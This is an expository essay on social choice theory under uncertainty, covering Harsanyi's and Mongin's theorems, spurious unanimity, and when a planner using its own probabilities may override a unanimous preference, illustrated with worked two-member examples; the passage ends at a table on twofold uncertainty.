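# Using the planner's own probabilities to evaluate collective choices

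## What goes wrong when people who disagree about the facts choose together?

Social choice theory studies how to rank options for a group based on what its members want or what is good for them. Governments face this problem when they decide on a dam or a vaccine programme, as do trustees when they invest for several beneficiaries. For a long time the theory left out uncertainty. The economists Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the classic theorems about social welfare concern people who know, and agree on, what each option will bring. Members of real groups often disagree both about what will happen and about what they would like to happen.

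The planner is whoever ranks the options for the group, such as a government, a trustee, an outside observer, or an AI system that acts for several people. The members are the people whose welfare the planner counts. It seems hard to deny that the planner should go along with the members when they all prefer the same option, and that it should be coherent. On the standard theory, being coherent means holding one set of probabilities and picking the option that does best on average according to them. When the members differ in both their probabilities and their values, a planner cannot in general meet both demands unless it copies one member's preferences, and even then it meets only a weak version of the first.

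One response is to let the planner value outcomes as the members do but weigh them with its own probabilities, even when this overrules a preference that every member shares. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable, and their disagreement depends on fairly exact definitions.

### States, prospects and unanimity

A *state* is one complete way in which the uncertain facts could turn out. A *prospect* is an option described by the outcome it gives each member in each state. If the only open question is whether it will rain, there are two states, and holding the village fair outdoors is a prospect with a pleasant outcome in one state and a wet one in the other. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent. The agent's *subjective expected utility* for a prospect is the average of those numbers over the states, with the agent's own probabilities as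 weights. For a prospect that yields outcome x₁ in state s₁, x₂ in state s₂ and so on up to state sₖ:

U = p(s₁)·u(x₁) + p(s₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(sₖ)·u(xₖ)

Everyone at a roulette table can use the same probabilities, but bettors at a horse race have to come up with their own, subjective ones. Leonard Savage, a statistician, showed in 1954 that the expected utility formula covers the horse race too. If an agent's preferences between prospects satisfy his seven axioms, the agent ranks prospects as if by computing an expected utility, and the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely. They determine the utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. Two agents can satisfy every axiom and still have different probabilities.

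The Pareto principle is the usual way to formalize respect for unanimity. It has two versions under uncertainty. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, the planner must prefer one prospect to another if every member prefers it using their own probabilities. Under the *ex post Pareto principle*, the planner must prefer one outcome to another if every member is better off with it once the state is known. The ex post principle is much weaker because it doesn't involve anyone's probabilities. It follows from the ex ante principle for any planner who ranks outcomes the same way in every state, because an outcome is equivalent to a prospect that yields that outcome in every state.

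The ex ante principle also comes in different strengths, which matter for the theorems. *Pareto indifference* applies only when all members are indifferent, and it requires the planner to be indifferent too. *Weak Pareto* applies only when every member strictly prefers the same prospect. *Strong Pareto* adds to Pareto indifference the case where some members strictly prefer a prospect and the rest are indifferent, and it requires the planner to prefer that prospect too.

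### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that seemed to reconcile unanimity with coherence. Suppose that every member ranks lotteries (options that come with known probabilities) by expected utility, that the planner does so too, and that the planner satisfies the Pareto principle for lotteries. Then the planner's utility for any lottery must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

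W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Pareto indifference is enough to give the weighted sum, but some of the weights may be negative. Under strong Pareto, the planner can choose weights that are all positive.

It is surprising that so much comes out of so little. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof with hardly any mathematics, and its central step is worth following, because the role of the probabilities is easy to see in it. Write an outcome as a pair, member 1's utility and then member 2's, and let the planner's value for (0, 0) be zero. Now toss a fair coin. A "together" lottery gives (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. An "apart" lottery gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. Each member has an even chance of 10 in both lotteries, so each member is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference the planner is too.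 Cancel the halves and the result is

W(10, 10) = W(10, 0) + W(0, 10).

The same argument works for any other pair of numbers, so the planner's value for an outcome always splits into one part for each member. Each part has to be proportional to that member's utility. Where only member 1 has anything at stake, the planner must rank lotteries as member 1 does, and two expected-utility scales that agree on every lottery can differ only in their zero and their unit. (The proof also needs any outcome for one member to be combinable with any outcome for the other. Harsanyi relied on this in 1955 and, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, made it explicit only in 1992.)

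If the coin is replaced with an event E that member 1 thinks is 80% likely and member 2 thinks is 20% likely, the central step fails. Member 1 is still indifferent, since both lotteries give member 1 the 10 if E happens. But member 2 sees a 20% chance of 10 in the together lottery and an 80% chance in the apart lottery, so there is no shared indifference for the planner to respect. Mongin and Pivato (2019) observe in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that giving everyone the same set of lotteries to rank imposes identical probabilities on the members and the planner. Harsanyi's theorem covers gambles like roulette, where everyone accepts the same probabilities, but most public decisions look more like a horse race, where people can disagree about them.

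A separate dispute concerns what the sum means. In *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) recount Amartya Sen's objection that a utility of this kind describes an agent's attitude to risk and need not measure the agent's welfare, so a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the point. If utility rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, the same theorem favours giving priority to the worse off over adding up well-being. The problem with probabilities arises whether or not the sum measures welfare.

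### Two members and three plans

Of the two members just described, member 1 gives E probability 0.8 and member 2 gives it 0.2. E can be anything they dispute. For example, E could be that the next ten summers will be wet, where member 1 owns land that does well in wet weather and member 2 owns land that does well in dry weather. We also assume that the utilities measure both members' welfare on a common scale. The members can choose between three plans, with outcomes again listed in the order (member 1, member 2).

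| Plan | If E | If not E | Worth to member 1 | Worth to member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Plan A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Plan B | (14, 0) | (0, 9) | 11.2 | 7.2 |

The last two columns show subjective expected utilities. Plan A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 both to member 1, who expects E, and to member 2, who expects the opposite. Plan B is worth 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 to member 1 and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 to member 2. Both members prefer each of these plans to the safe plan, so a planner who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle must also rank A and B above the safe plan.

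The alternative is the *ex post criterion*, under which the planner first works out how good each outcome is for the group and then averages over the states with its own probabilities p:

W = Σₛ p(s) · [r₁u₁(s) + r₂u₂(s) + … + rₙuₙ(s)]

Here uᵢ(s) is the utility that the prospect gives member i in state s, and rᵢ is the weight the planner puts on member i. The expression in brackets is the planner's *welfare function*, the rule that turns the members' utilities in an outcome into one social value. The formula does not use the members' own probabilities.

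With both weights equal to 1, the safe plan scores 12 in either state. Plan A scores 10 in either state, so the planner rejects it whatever it believes about the summers. Plan B scores 14 if E and 9 if not, for an expected score of 9 + 5p(E), so the planner accepts it only if p(E) is above 0.6. A planner who adopts member 1's probability accepts B, while one who adopts member 2's, or the average of 0.5, rejects it.

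These verdicts depend on the welfare function as well as on p. If the planner weights member 1 at three quarters and member 2 at one quarter, plan A is worth 2.5 + 5p(E) against 6 for the safe plan, so the planner accepts A once p(E) passes 0.7. A planner who cares about equality might instead add the square roots of the utilities. The safe plan then scores about 4.9, while plan B scores about 3.7 if E and 3 if not, so the planner rejects B as well, whatever p is. Mongin and Pivato's survey describes a general form of the ex post criterion that requires only that social value rise with the members' utilities, so using a weighted sum is an additional assumption.

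### Why the two demands clash

Comparing coefficients shows that no choice of weights or of p lets a planner satisfy both demands.

Start with a planner who respects the ex ante Pareto principle. Such a planner adds up the members' expected utilities, each computed with that member's own probabilities:

Σᵢ aᵢ · Σₛ pᵢ(s)·uᵢ(s)

In this sum, one unit of utility for member i in state s counts for aᵢpᵢ(s). Under the ex post criterion the same unit counts for rᵢp(s). A planner who meets both demands needs the two sums to rank all prospects alike. Since a prospect can change any one member's utility in any one state while leaving everything else alone, the rankings can coincide only if the coefficients are proportional, and with a suitable choice of unit they are equal:

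aᵢ·pᵢ(s) = rᵢ·p(s), for every member i and every state s.

Summing this over the states gives aᵢ = rᵢ, because the probabilities on each side sum to 1. Since the weights are positive, we can divide by aᵢ to get pᵢ(s) = p(s). Every member must therefore have the same probabilities as the planner, and as each other.

In the example, member 1's equations hold only if p(E) is four times p(not E), while member 2's hold only if p(E) is one quarter of p(not E), so no p satisfies both.

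The clash also appears, without algebra, when a planner adds up the members' own expected utilities with equal weights. This planner values (10, 0) for certain at 10, and (0, 10) for certain also at 10, but the safe plan at 12. So it ranks the safe outcome above both of the outcomes that plan A could produce. Yet it values plan A at 8 + 8 = 16 and chooses it over the safe plan. Once the state is known and the planner compares the outcomes by the values it gives them when they are certain, it is sure to regard the plan it chose as the worse one. This breaks what decision theorists call *statewise dominance*, the rule that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state.

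The ex post planner never does this, but may reject a change that every member wants. Adjusting the weights doesn't remove the problem. A weight of three quarters on member 1 led the planner to accept plan A, but that planner will still reject other changes that both members want. Suppose the planner has p(E) = 0.8, as member 1 does, and consider a change that costs member 2 one unit if E and gains member 2 one unit if not. Member 2, who has p(E) = 0.2, values the change at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The planner values it at −0.6 for member 2 and multiplies this by a quarter to get a loss of 0.15. Add a sure gain of a tenth of a unit for member 1, which the planner counts as 0.075. Both members now want the change, but the planner still refuses it. One can build a case like this whenever a member with a positive weight has probabilities different from the planner's.

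### Mongin's impossibility theorem

The comparison of coefficients relied on the assumption that a planner who respects ex ante unanimity adds up expected utilities. Combining preferences in some other way would not avoid the trouble, because the sum follows from a theorem. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin proves that if the planner and the members satisfy the basic axioms of expected utility, Pareto indifference holds exactly when the planner's utility for prospects is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. He works in a framework where outcomes can be lotteries, which makes the proof short. In Savage's framework, which has no given probabilities, he had to derive the sum by a special construction that relies on Savage's assumption that events can be divided into ever finer parts.

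Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) contains that construction and the result that now carries his name. Suppose two members have different utilities and different probabilities, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. If both members and the planner satisfy Savage's axioms, the planner cannot satisfy strong Pareto.

In their survey, Mongin and Pivato explain the result by counting terms. With two members and two states, the sum of the members' expected utilities has four terms, one for each member in each state, whereas the planner's own expected utility has only two, one for each state. The four terms can reduce to two if half of them vanish, which means that one member does not count, or if something factors out. If the members share probabilities, these factor out and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If the members share utilities, these factor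 out and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the members'. If the members differ in both, nothing factors out, so the terms can reduce only if one member does not count.

The planner can satisfy weak Pareto by adopting one member's probabilities and utilities, though this is an unappealing solution. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* proves that it is the only solution for two members who differ in both. Such a planner never goes against a unanimous strict preference because it always shares its chosen member's preferences. Strong Pareto rules out even this solution, because the planner is indifferent whenever the chosen member is, even if the other member has a strict preference.

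In larger groups, the dictatorship and impossibility results require the members to be sufficiently diverse. For utilities, this can mean that for each member there is a pair of options that only that member has a preference between. Strong Pareto then again requires all members to have the same probabilities. When one member's utilities or probabilities are a mixture of other members', acceptable compromises sometimes exist, but these are coincidences that a planner can hardly count on.

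Before Mongin, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, had proved an impossibility for groups that combine their beliefs and their values separately. Welfare economists had also met the problem in the 1970s and early 1980s, under more restrictive assumptions about goods and consumers. Mongin's version needs none of the assumptions about goods. Mongin and Pivato later sharpened the conflict in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, where they derive both the additive form and the identical probabilities from little more than the ex ante Pareto principle and a planner whose ranking of outcomes is the same in every state. They also derive, rather than assume, that the members maximise expected utility.

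### The ways out

Relaxing expected utility theory, the obvious response to the impossibility, does little to avoid it. Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle (roughly, that states in which two prospects have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them), has many critics. But Mongin and Pivato report in their survey that the impossibility still holds when statewise dominance, which few people want a planner to violate, replaces this axiom.

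A planner can keep the ex ante Pareto principle in full if its ranking of outcomes may vary with the state. This is sometimes reasonable in its own right. Mongin and Pivato give the example of a greenhouse effect so extreme that it nearly destroys life on earth, in which case a planner might stop caring about income differences that matter a good deal in normal conditions. But the planner's preferences then no longer determine its probabilities. Mongin considers this too great a loss, because it removes the paradox only by giving up the Bayesian theory that gave rise to it. When he adds enough structure to recover the probabilities, versions of the impossibility return for parts of the state space.

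Another possibility is to restrict the ex ante principle so that unanimity binds the planner only in some cases. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying it only to prospects that depend on events to which all the members give the same probabilities. The theorems on twofold uncertainty use a different restriction.

The last option is to give up the ex ante principle where it conflicts with the ex post criterion, and let the planner use its own probabilities. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) reports that most writers lean towards keeping the planner's rationality and dropping the Pareto principle. He thought their usual argument incomplete because it rests entirely on the claim that the planner should maximise expected utility, which does not follow from the claim that the members should. He therefore looked for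 an independent objection to the Pareto principle and found it in what he called spurious unanimity, where people agree on a prospect because their disagreements about probabilities and about values offset each other.

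## Why would a planner set aside a unanimous preference?

Economists were already setting unanimous preferences aside when Mongin introduced the idea of spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato credit early statements of the conflict to Ross Starr and Peter Hammond. Both studied markets, where people who disagree about the future can trade on their disagreement and all expect to gain. Starr objected to judging outcomes by expected gains. Hammond argued that a planner who relies on expected gains will later want to take them back.

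### Expectations and results

Starr's *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty* (1973) starts from Kenneth Arrow's idea that people could trade contracts for delivery in a particular state, so that wheat in a wet year and wheat in a dry year count as different goods. This seemed to remove uncertainty from the theory of markets. A perfect market in such contracts reaches what Starr calls an *Arrow optimum*, where no other distribution of the contracts would raise one trader's expected utility, calculated with that trader's own probabilities, without lowering another's. Starr thought this standard "a normative dead end", because "we are not so much interested in expectations as in results". He proposed *ex post Pareto optimality* instead, which requires that, given the state that actually occurred, no other distribution would have given one trader more realised utility without giving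 another less.

A market can pass Arrow's test but fail Starr's. Suppose there are two traders, one good and two kinds of weather. Each trader can buy claims that pay one unit of the good next year if the weather is wet, at a price of 0.4 units today. Trader 1 thinks wet weather is 80% likely and buys until one more unit in a wet year would be worth half as much as one more unit today. Trader 2 thinks it is 20% likely and stops when one more unit in a wet year would still be worth twice as much as one more unit today. At that point, each trader values another claim at exactly its price (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for Trader 1 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for Trader 2), so neither wants to trade further.

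Then the wet year comes. If trader 1 had given trader 2 a little wet-year consumption in exchange for the same amount a year earlier, both would have been better off, because each would have received consumption worth twice as much to them as what they gave up.

Let pᵢ(s) be the probability trader i gives state s, and let mᵢ(s) be what a little more consumption in that state is worth to trader i, measured in consumption today. Trading stops when pᵢ(s)·mᵢ(s) equals the price of consumption in state s for every trader. But Starr's test requires mᵢ(s) to be the same for every trader, and both conditions can hold only if all traders gave state s the same probability. So with smooth utility functions, the market outcome fails the test if traders disagreed at all about the probability of the state that occurs. Starr's theorem also covers utility functions with kinks, for which the outcome may pass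 despite small disagreements. In that case, the outcome is sure to fail unless the traders' probabilities for the state that occurs are "universally similar", meaning that some single probability and set of prices would have led all the traders to the choices they made. If the traders disagree this much about every state, the outcome fails whichever state occurs.

This weakens the case for unanimity less than it seems to. Suppose claims for a dry year also cost 0.4 units. Then some of today's goods should have gone from trader 2 to trader 1 if the year is wet, and from trader 1 to trader 2 if it is dry. Nobody can arrange both. Starr himself says that no redistribution made in advance would leave everyone better off in every state, because it would have raised everyone's expected utility and the market would not have been at an Arrow optimum. He also proves that the goods on hand in any one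 period and state are already well distributed among the traders. The fault lies in how much each trader consumed earlier, which can no longer be changed.

The result also does not favour a planner with better probabilities. In a pure exchange economy, the outcome passes Starr's test whenever the traders gave the realised state the same probability, even if they all thought it next to impossible. The test also does not rule out plan A, which gives one member 10 and the other 0, because one member is better off with plan A than with the safe plan however the summers turn out. To reject plan A, a planner has to weigh one member's gain of 4 against the other's loss of 6, and Starr's test does not involve such comparisons.

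### Bets the planner would want to undo

Hammond compares gains and losses across people. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that his 1981 paper on the subject tried to extend some of Starr's results to many periods. The most readable version of his case is his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), which uses the example of a bet on the Grand National. Mr A and Mrs B start with equal incomes, but Mr A thinks a horse is more likely to win than Mrs B does. At any odds between their two estimates, a small bet raises the expected utility of both but guarantees that one ends up richer than the other. So if a planner wants equal incomes in every state, both people will prefer something else whenever their probabilities differ.

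Hammond sides with the planner because of *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an agent who makes a plan should still want to carry it out later, unless something happens that the plan did not allow for. He argues that planners who do not maximise expected welfare with one set of probabilities are likely to revise their choices as events unfold. They have to guard against their own later decisions, as a potential addict would be wise to do before taking the drug.

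Plan A shows how the reversal happens when the planner who adds up the members' own expected utilities with equal weights can still switch plans after the weather is known. By then, both members give the true state probability 1.

| Planner's value for | Beforehand | After E | After not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe plan | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The planner prefers plan A beforehand but the safe plan afterwards, whichever state occurs. Suppose that switching takes half a unit from each member. The planner will still switch, because the total after switching is 5.5 + 5.5 = 11, compared with 10 under plan A. Everyone then ends up with less than if the planner had chosen the safe plan from the start. A planner that foresees this values plan A at 11 if it can switch later and at 16 if it cannot, and values the safe plan at 12. It would therefore give up as much as 4 units in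 advance to block a switch that it is certain to want later. An ex post planner with equal weights has no switch to block, because it prefers the safe plan both before and after.

The legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, cite Hammond (1983) for the finding that only the ex post approach is consistent over time for all kinds of welfare functions. There are two ways to resist this conclusion, and Hammond knew of both.

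One is to let the weights on the members depend on the state. The sum of the members' expected utilities can be regrouped by state:

Σₛ [a₁p₁(s)·u₁(s) + a₂p₂(s)·u₂(s)]

If a planner keeps using the bracket for the state that occurs, it never changes its mind. After E it gives member 1 a weight of 0.8 and member 2 a weight of 0.2, so plan A is worth 8 and the safe plan 6, and it keeps plan A. Hammond mentions this scheme in a footnote and calls it "completely indefensible". He does not explain why, but presumably he objects to how the planner would treat the members afterwards. After a run of wet summers, it would take almost four units from member 2 to give one to member 1 in every later decision, even those unrelated to the weather, only because member 1 had expected rain. The weights look less odd for the bet itself, since a person who bets on rain and wins has some claim to the winnings.

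The other way is for the planner to take the past into account. In Mongin's interview, Hammond says he finds it "entirely compelling" that an agent's later choices should depend only on the options that remain. The decision theorists Mark Machina and Ned McClennen disagree, and McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" allows an agent to stick to an earlier resolution. A resolute planner would treat plan A as an agreement that the members accepted, so member 1 would keep the 10 once E had happened. Hammond's argument therefore has little force against people who think a planner should honour agreements, because it works only for those who already accept that bygones are bygones.

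Hammond also considers the view, which he attributes to the economist Milton Friedman, that people have a right to take risks and keep what they win. He replies that consistency would then require failed risk-takers to bear all their losses too, even if they had to sell themselves and their heirs into slavery to pay their debts. Modern capitalist societies already limit the right by letting such people go bankrupt. Hammond doubts that the right extends beyond fairly small risks. His argument is a good reason to limit the right, but it does not show that the right excludes plan A, in which nobody goes into debt.

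His chapter contains another argument that doesn't depend on reversals. A planner that counts people's utilities as they themselves expect them lets them live in what he calls a fool's paradise, and may choose policies that raise their expectations over policies that improve their lives. It even has a motive to deceive them, because convincing member 1 that rain was certain and member 2 that drought was certain would raise the value of plan A from 16 to 20 without changing any outcome. Defenders of the ex ante principle can add a rule against lying, but the principle itself gives no reason for one.

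This leaves open which probabilities the planner should use. In 1982 Hammond assumed that they should reflect the planner's own information. In the interview he adds that an ex post planner could also use the members' probabilities, provided it combined them separately from their utilities. Planners with different probabilities can disagree about plan B even if each is consistent over time.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

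Mongin asks, without assuming a market or a second stage, why a unanimous preference should bind a planner at all. He suspects that the Pareto principle's appeal comes from other ideas. One is democracy, but a unanimous vote need not reflect a unanimous preference, since people can vote for a candidate they do not prefer. Another is welfare, but a smoker may prefer to go on smoking when stopping would be better on the whole. A preference can also be a mere taste, even if everybody shares it. So if unanimity binds the planner, it must be because of people's reasons for their preferences.

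Mongin turns this into three conditions that any defensible version of the principle has to meet:

1. The planner should have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. The members' preferences between the options are not by themselves such a reason.
3. The planner's reasons come only from the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them.

Together, the second and third conditions mean that the planner can draw reasons only from the members' own. If the members have the same reasons for their preference, the planner can adopt them. But if their reasons conflict, the planner needs a principle for choosing between them. The third condition does not provide one, so the planner has no reason to follow the shared preference.

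Mongin gives the example of a bridge between two countries, L and T. L is poor but not miserable, with old traditions of handicraft and farming. T, across the river, has grown rich quickly at some cost to its traditions and environment. One group in L expects the bridge to bring so many people, products and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to it. Everyone else in L thinks the country is too small to interest T's businessmen. They expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening the way of life they treasure. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of L agree, and they all do. Mongin holds that their agreement carries no normative weight and that the organisation should not use it to justify the bridge.

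He also puts the point in algebra. Let c and c′ be two outcomes, with member 1 preferring c and member 2 preferring c′. Prospect a gives c if E and c′ if not, while prospect b does the reverse. For each member i, the difference in expected utility between a and b factors neatly:

Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(b) = [pᵢ(E) − pᵢ(not E)] · [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)]

Member 1 thinks E is the more likely event and prefers c, so both brackets are positive, and so is their product. Member 2 thinks E is the less likely event and prefers c′, so both brackets are negative and their product is also positive. In the running example, let a be plan A and b its mirror image, which gives (0, 10) if E occurs and (10, 0) if it does not. Member 1's advantage from plan A is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Member 2's is (−0.6) × (−10) = 6.

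In Savage's framework, such cases arise whenever two members' probabilities differ at all and the members rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose member 1 gives an event probability 0.6 and member 2 gives it 0.55, so both think it more likely than not. Both also think a certain spinner has a 0.9 chance of landing on red. Member 1 then gives probability 0.54 to the event happening and the spinner landing on red, while member 2 gives it 0.495. These probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, so the algebra applies.

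The best-known example comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), in which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed restricting the ex ante principle. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. One will win and the other will die, and each is confident that he will win. The duel has the same structure as plan A, with "member 1 wins" as E and backing down as the safe plan. If each man puts his own chance of winning at 0.8, their chances add up to 1.6. Member 1 should want to fight only if p(E) is above 0.6, and member 2 only if it is below 0.4, so no single probability could make the duel attractive to both.

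Mongin and Pivato report that the objection has become fairly well accepted. But Mongin says explicitly that spurious unanimity does not commit the planner to the opposite preference. The planner's deliberation has no determinate outcome, so the international organisation may build the bridge or not.

Mongin's third condition rules out the remedy that an ex post planner would like to use. A planner who refuses the bridge because, by its own probabilities, T will probably overwhelm L has brought in a judgement of its own. Getting from Mongin's conclusion to the ex post criterion therefore takes a further argument. Hammond's demand for consistency might provide one, because it requires the planner to have a single set of probabilities. Superior information might provide another. The missing argument matters little for plan A, which a planner with equal weights rejects in any case, but it matters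 a great deal for plan B, where the verdict depends on the planner's probabilities. Mongin found the ex post school "rather uninformative" on how the planner should arrive at its probabilities.

### What counts as the same reason?

A critic can object that the duellists do share a reason, since each expects to do better by fighting. If reasons are described that broadly, no unanimity is ever spurious. Mongin concedes that the diagnosis depends on how finely one divides people's reasons, but he replies that expected utility theory settles how to divide them, because it has only two kinds of consideration, probabilities and utilities.

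That rules out the broad description, but it seems to reject too many unanimous preferences. Consider a plan C that gives (9, 7) if E and (7, 9) if not. Member 1 thinks E likely and does better if E, while member 2 thinks E unlikely and does better if not. Both value plan C at 8.6, above the 6 of the safe plan. By Mongin's test, their reasons conflict as sharply as they do over plan A. Yet both members get more than 6 whether or not E occurs, so their disagreement makes no difference to the choice, and the ex post Pareto principle itself requires the planner to prefer plan C.

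Ordinary trade raises a similar difficulty. Two people who swap an umbrella for a book have opposite preferences about which object to own, but few people would call their agreement spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain the difference by saying that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas trade on incompatible beliefs may be a sign that at least one party is mistaken. This seems a better place to draw the line than at any difference in reasons, since the trouble with the duel is that the two men cannot both be right to want it. But to call one of them mistaken, a planner has to assume that the evidence supports some probabilities better than others, and Savage's theory, which allows both 0.8 and 0.2, does not supply that assumption.

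Mongin extended his objection to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and bring more convenience to the poor. The "cynics" welcome the loss of tradition but would rather not see the poor better off, because the poor might then demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" regret the loss and welcome the convenience. Suppose each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the one it dislikes at −1. Both then support the bridge with a net value of 2, and an ex post planner adds these up and approves it. Mongin thinks the planner has no more reason to follow unanimity here than in the uncertain case. If he is right, the objection also counts against the ex post Pareto principle, and therefore against the ex post criterion. Anyone who uses spurious unanimity to argue for that criterion therefore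 has to reject Mongin's extension, and could do so on the grounds that beliefs can be wrong while tastes cannot.

### Unequal outcomes

In all the cases so far, the planner overrode a unanimous preference because people disagreed about the facts. Hammond pointed out that shared probabilities are not enough to reconcile the ex ante and ex post approaches, because the welfare function must also be a weighted sum of utilities. Adler and Sanchirico examine the case where everyone agrees on the probabilities but the planner cares about inequality.

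In one example, a policy has an equal chance of raising Janet's well-being or John's by 900 units, and an alternative would raise both by 400 for certain. Each expects to gain 450 units from the uncertain policy, so both prefer it. But that policy is sure to leave one of them 900 units ahead of the other, so a planner who dislikes inequality enough will choose the certain one, even though everyone agrees on the probabilities.

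Plan A can play the same part. Let both members and the planner give E a probability of 0.5, so that plan A is worth 5 to each member, and let the alternative be 4.9 each for certain. Both members prefer plan A. A planner who adds up utilities agrees with them, since 10 is more than 9.8. A planner who adds up square roots does not:

- Plan A gives √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 in either state.
- The certain plan gives √4.9 + √4.9 ≈ 4.43.

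This planner would choose the certain plan even if it gave each member only 2.6, barely half of what each expects from plan A.

Adler and Sanchirico prove that every continuous welfare function that favours equality, not just one that uses square roots, will lead an ex post planner to override a unanimous preference in some cases. If a fair lottery decides who gets which of any unequal set of utilities, everyone expects the average. A planner who favours equality would rather give everyone the average for certain, and will still prefer the certain option if it gives everyone very slightly less. Every member then prefers the lottery. The choice between Plan A and 4.9 each is an example, with an average of 5 and a reduction of 0.1.

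Adler and Sanchirico think the planner should not give way to a unanimous preference. The planner disagrees with the members because each of them considers only their own prospects, while the planner also considers how well-being is distributed. They also give a version of Hammond's argument. Suppose a planner judges the equality of people's expectations instead of their outcomes, and values a pair of utilities by adding them and subtracting half the gap between them. It has 100 units that must go to one of two people, tosses a coin to decide which, and may give up one unit to toss again. After the first toss, giving the winner 100 has a value of only 100 − 50 = 50. Tossing again restores equal prospects, with 49.5 expected for each person, and has a value of 99. The planner therefore tosses again, then faces the same choice with 99 units, and continues until only two units are left.

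Here too, one can answer by taking the past into account. Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* mentions a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal under which expected utilities matter only at the relevant time, so one fair toss is enough. This would also accommodate the economist Peter Diamond's view that tossing a coin for a prize is better than handing it to one person outright, whereas an ex post planner is indifferent between the two. Adler and Sanchirico reply that procedural fairness is a different value from well-being and lies outside a theory that counts only well-being. That is true, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a planner should care about both.

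The square-root planner has a more serious flaw. Suppose a gamble gives (10, 10) if E and (0, 0) if not, with the probability of E still at 0.5. Everyone ends up equally well off in either case. Each member expects 5 and prefers the gamble to 4.9 for certain. The square-root planner values the gamble at half of 2 × √10, or 3.16, the same as plan A, and rejects it too. This planner is more cautious than the people it acts for, even when no inequality is at stake. It would even overrule Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, about which risks to take for himself. Adler and Sanchirico grant that this is troubling, but suggest that some readers may accept it as justified paternalism, at least in a society of many people. Fleurbaey asks whether a concern about inequality can justify such paternalism when there is no inequality.

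They also point out that not every welfare function that favours equality behaves like this. One that subtracts half the gap, like the coin-tossing planner's but applied to outcomes, values plan A at 10 − 5 = 5 and the certain plan at 9.8, so it ranks the certain plan higher, against the members' preference. It values the shared gamble at 10 and ranks it above the certain plan, as the members do, so it departs from their preferences only because of inequality.

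Even that disagreement disappears if the winner can compensate the loser without loss. Plan A followed by a transfer of 5 gives each member 5 in either state, and everyone, including the planner, prefers that to 4.9. Real transfers usually involve some loss. If a fifth of the amount transferred is lost, equal shares come to only about 4.4 each, and the planner again prefers the certain plan.

A planner may overrule a unanimous preference because it disagrees with the members about the facts, because it cares about inequality, or often for both reasons. One can separate these reasons by asking whether the members would still want the plan if they all adopted the planner's probabilities. In the original example, where the safe plan gives 6 each, they would not, because at any shared probability at least one of them would reject plan A. New evidence that brought the members' beliefs together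 would therefore end the conflict. If the safe plan instead gives 4.9 each and everyone assigns E a probability of 0.5, the members already share the planner's probabilities and still want plan A. No amount of evidence about the weather would resolve that conflict, so a planner who overrules them has to defend its view of equality.

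## What do the twofold uncertainty theorems prove?

The members' disagreement about the weather gives a planner a reason to distrust their shared preference for plan A, but not their shared preferences about bets on a coin that they all consider fair. So a planner might follow unanimous preferences about the coin while using its own probabilities for the weather. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato prove that this is possible, and that such a planner has to add up the members' utilities. A companion theorem covers planners who instead keep the ex ante Pareto principle in full. Those planners must do without probabilities for the weather, and the weight they give each member changes with how the weather turns out.

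### States with two parts

Mongin and Pivato write each state as a pair (s, o). In the running example, s is the weather (E or not E) and o is the side on which a coin lands. Each part can take any finite number of values, with a minimum of two. A prospect is an array with one payoff for each member in each state, so with two members, two kinds of weather and two sides of the coin, it has eight payoffs. The payoffs can be amounts of some good or, as here, utilities.

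| Plan | E, heads | E, tails | Not E, heads | Not E, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Plan A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Plan D | (10, 4) | (4, 10) | (10, 4) | (4, 10) |

Plan D is new and depends only on the coin. If the coin is fair, plan D is worth 7 to each member, so both prefer it to the safe plan, but they still prefer plan A, which they value at 8.

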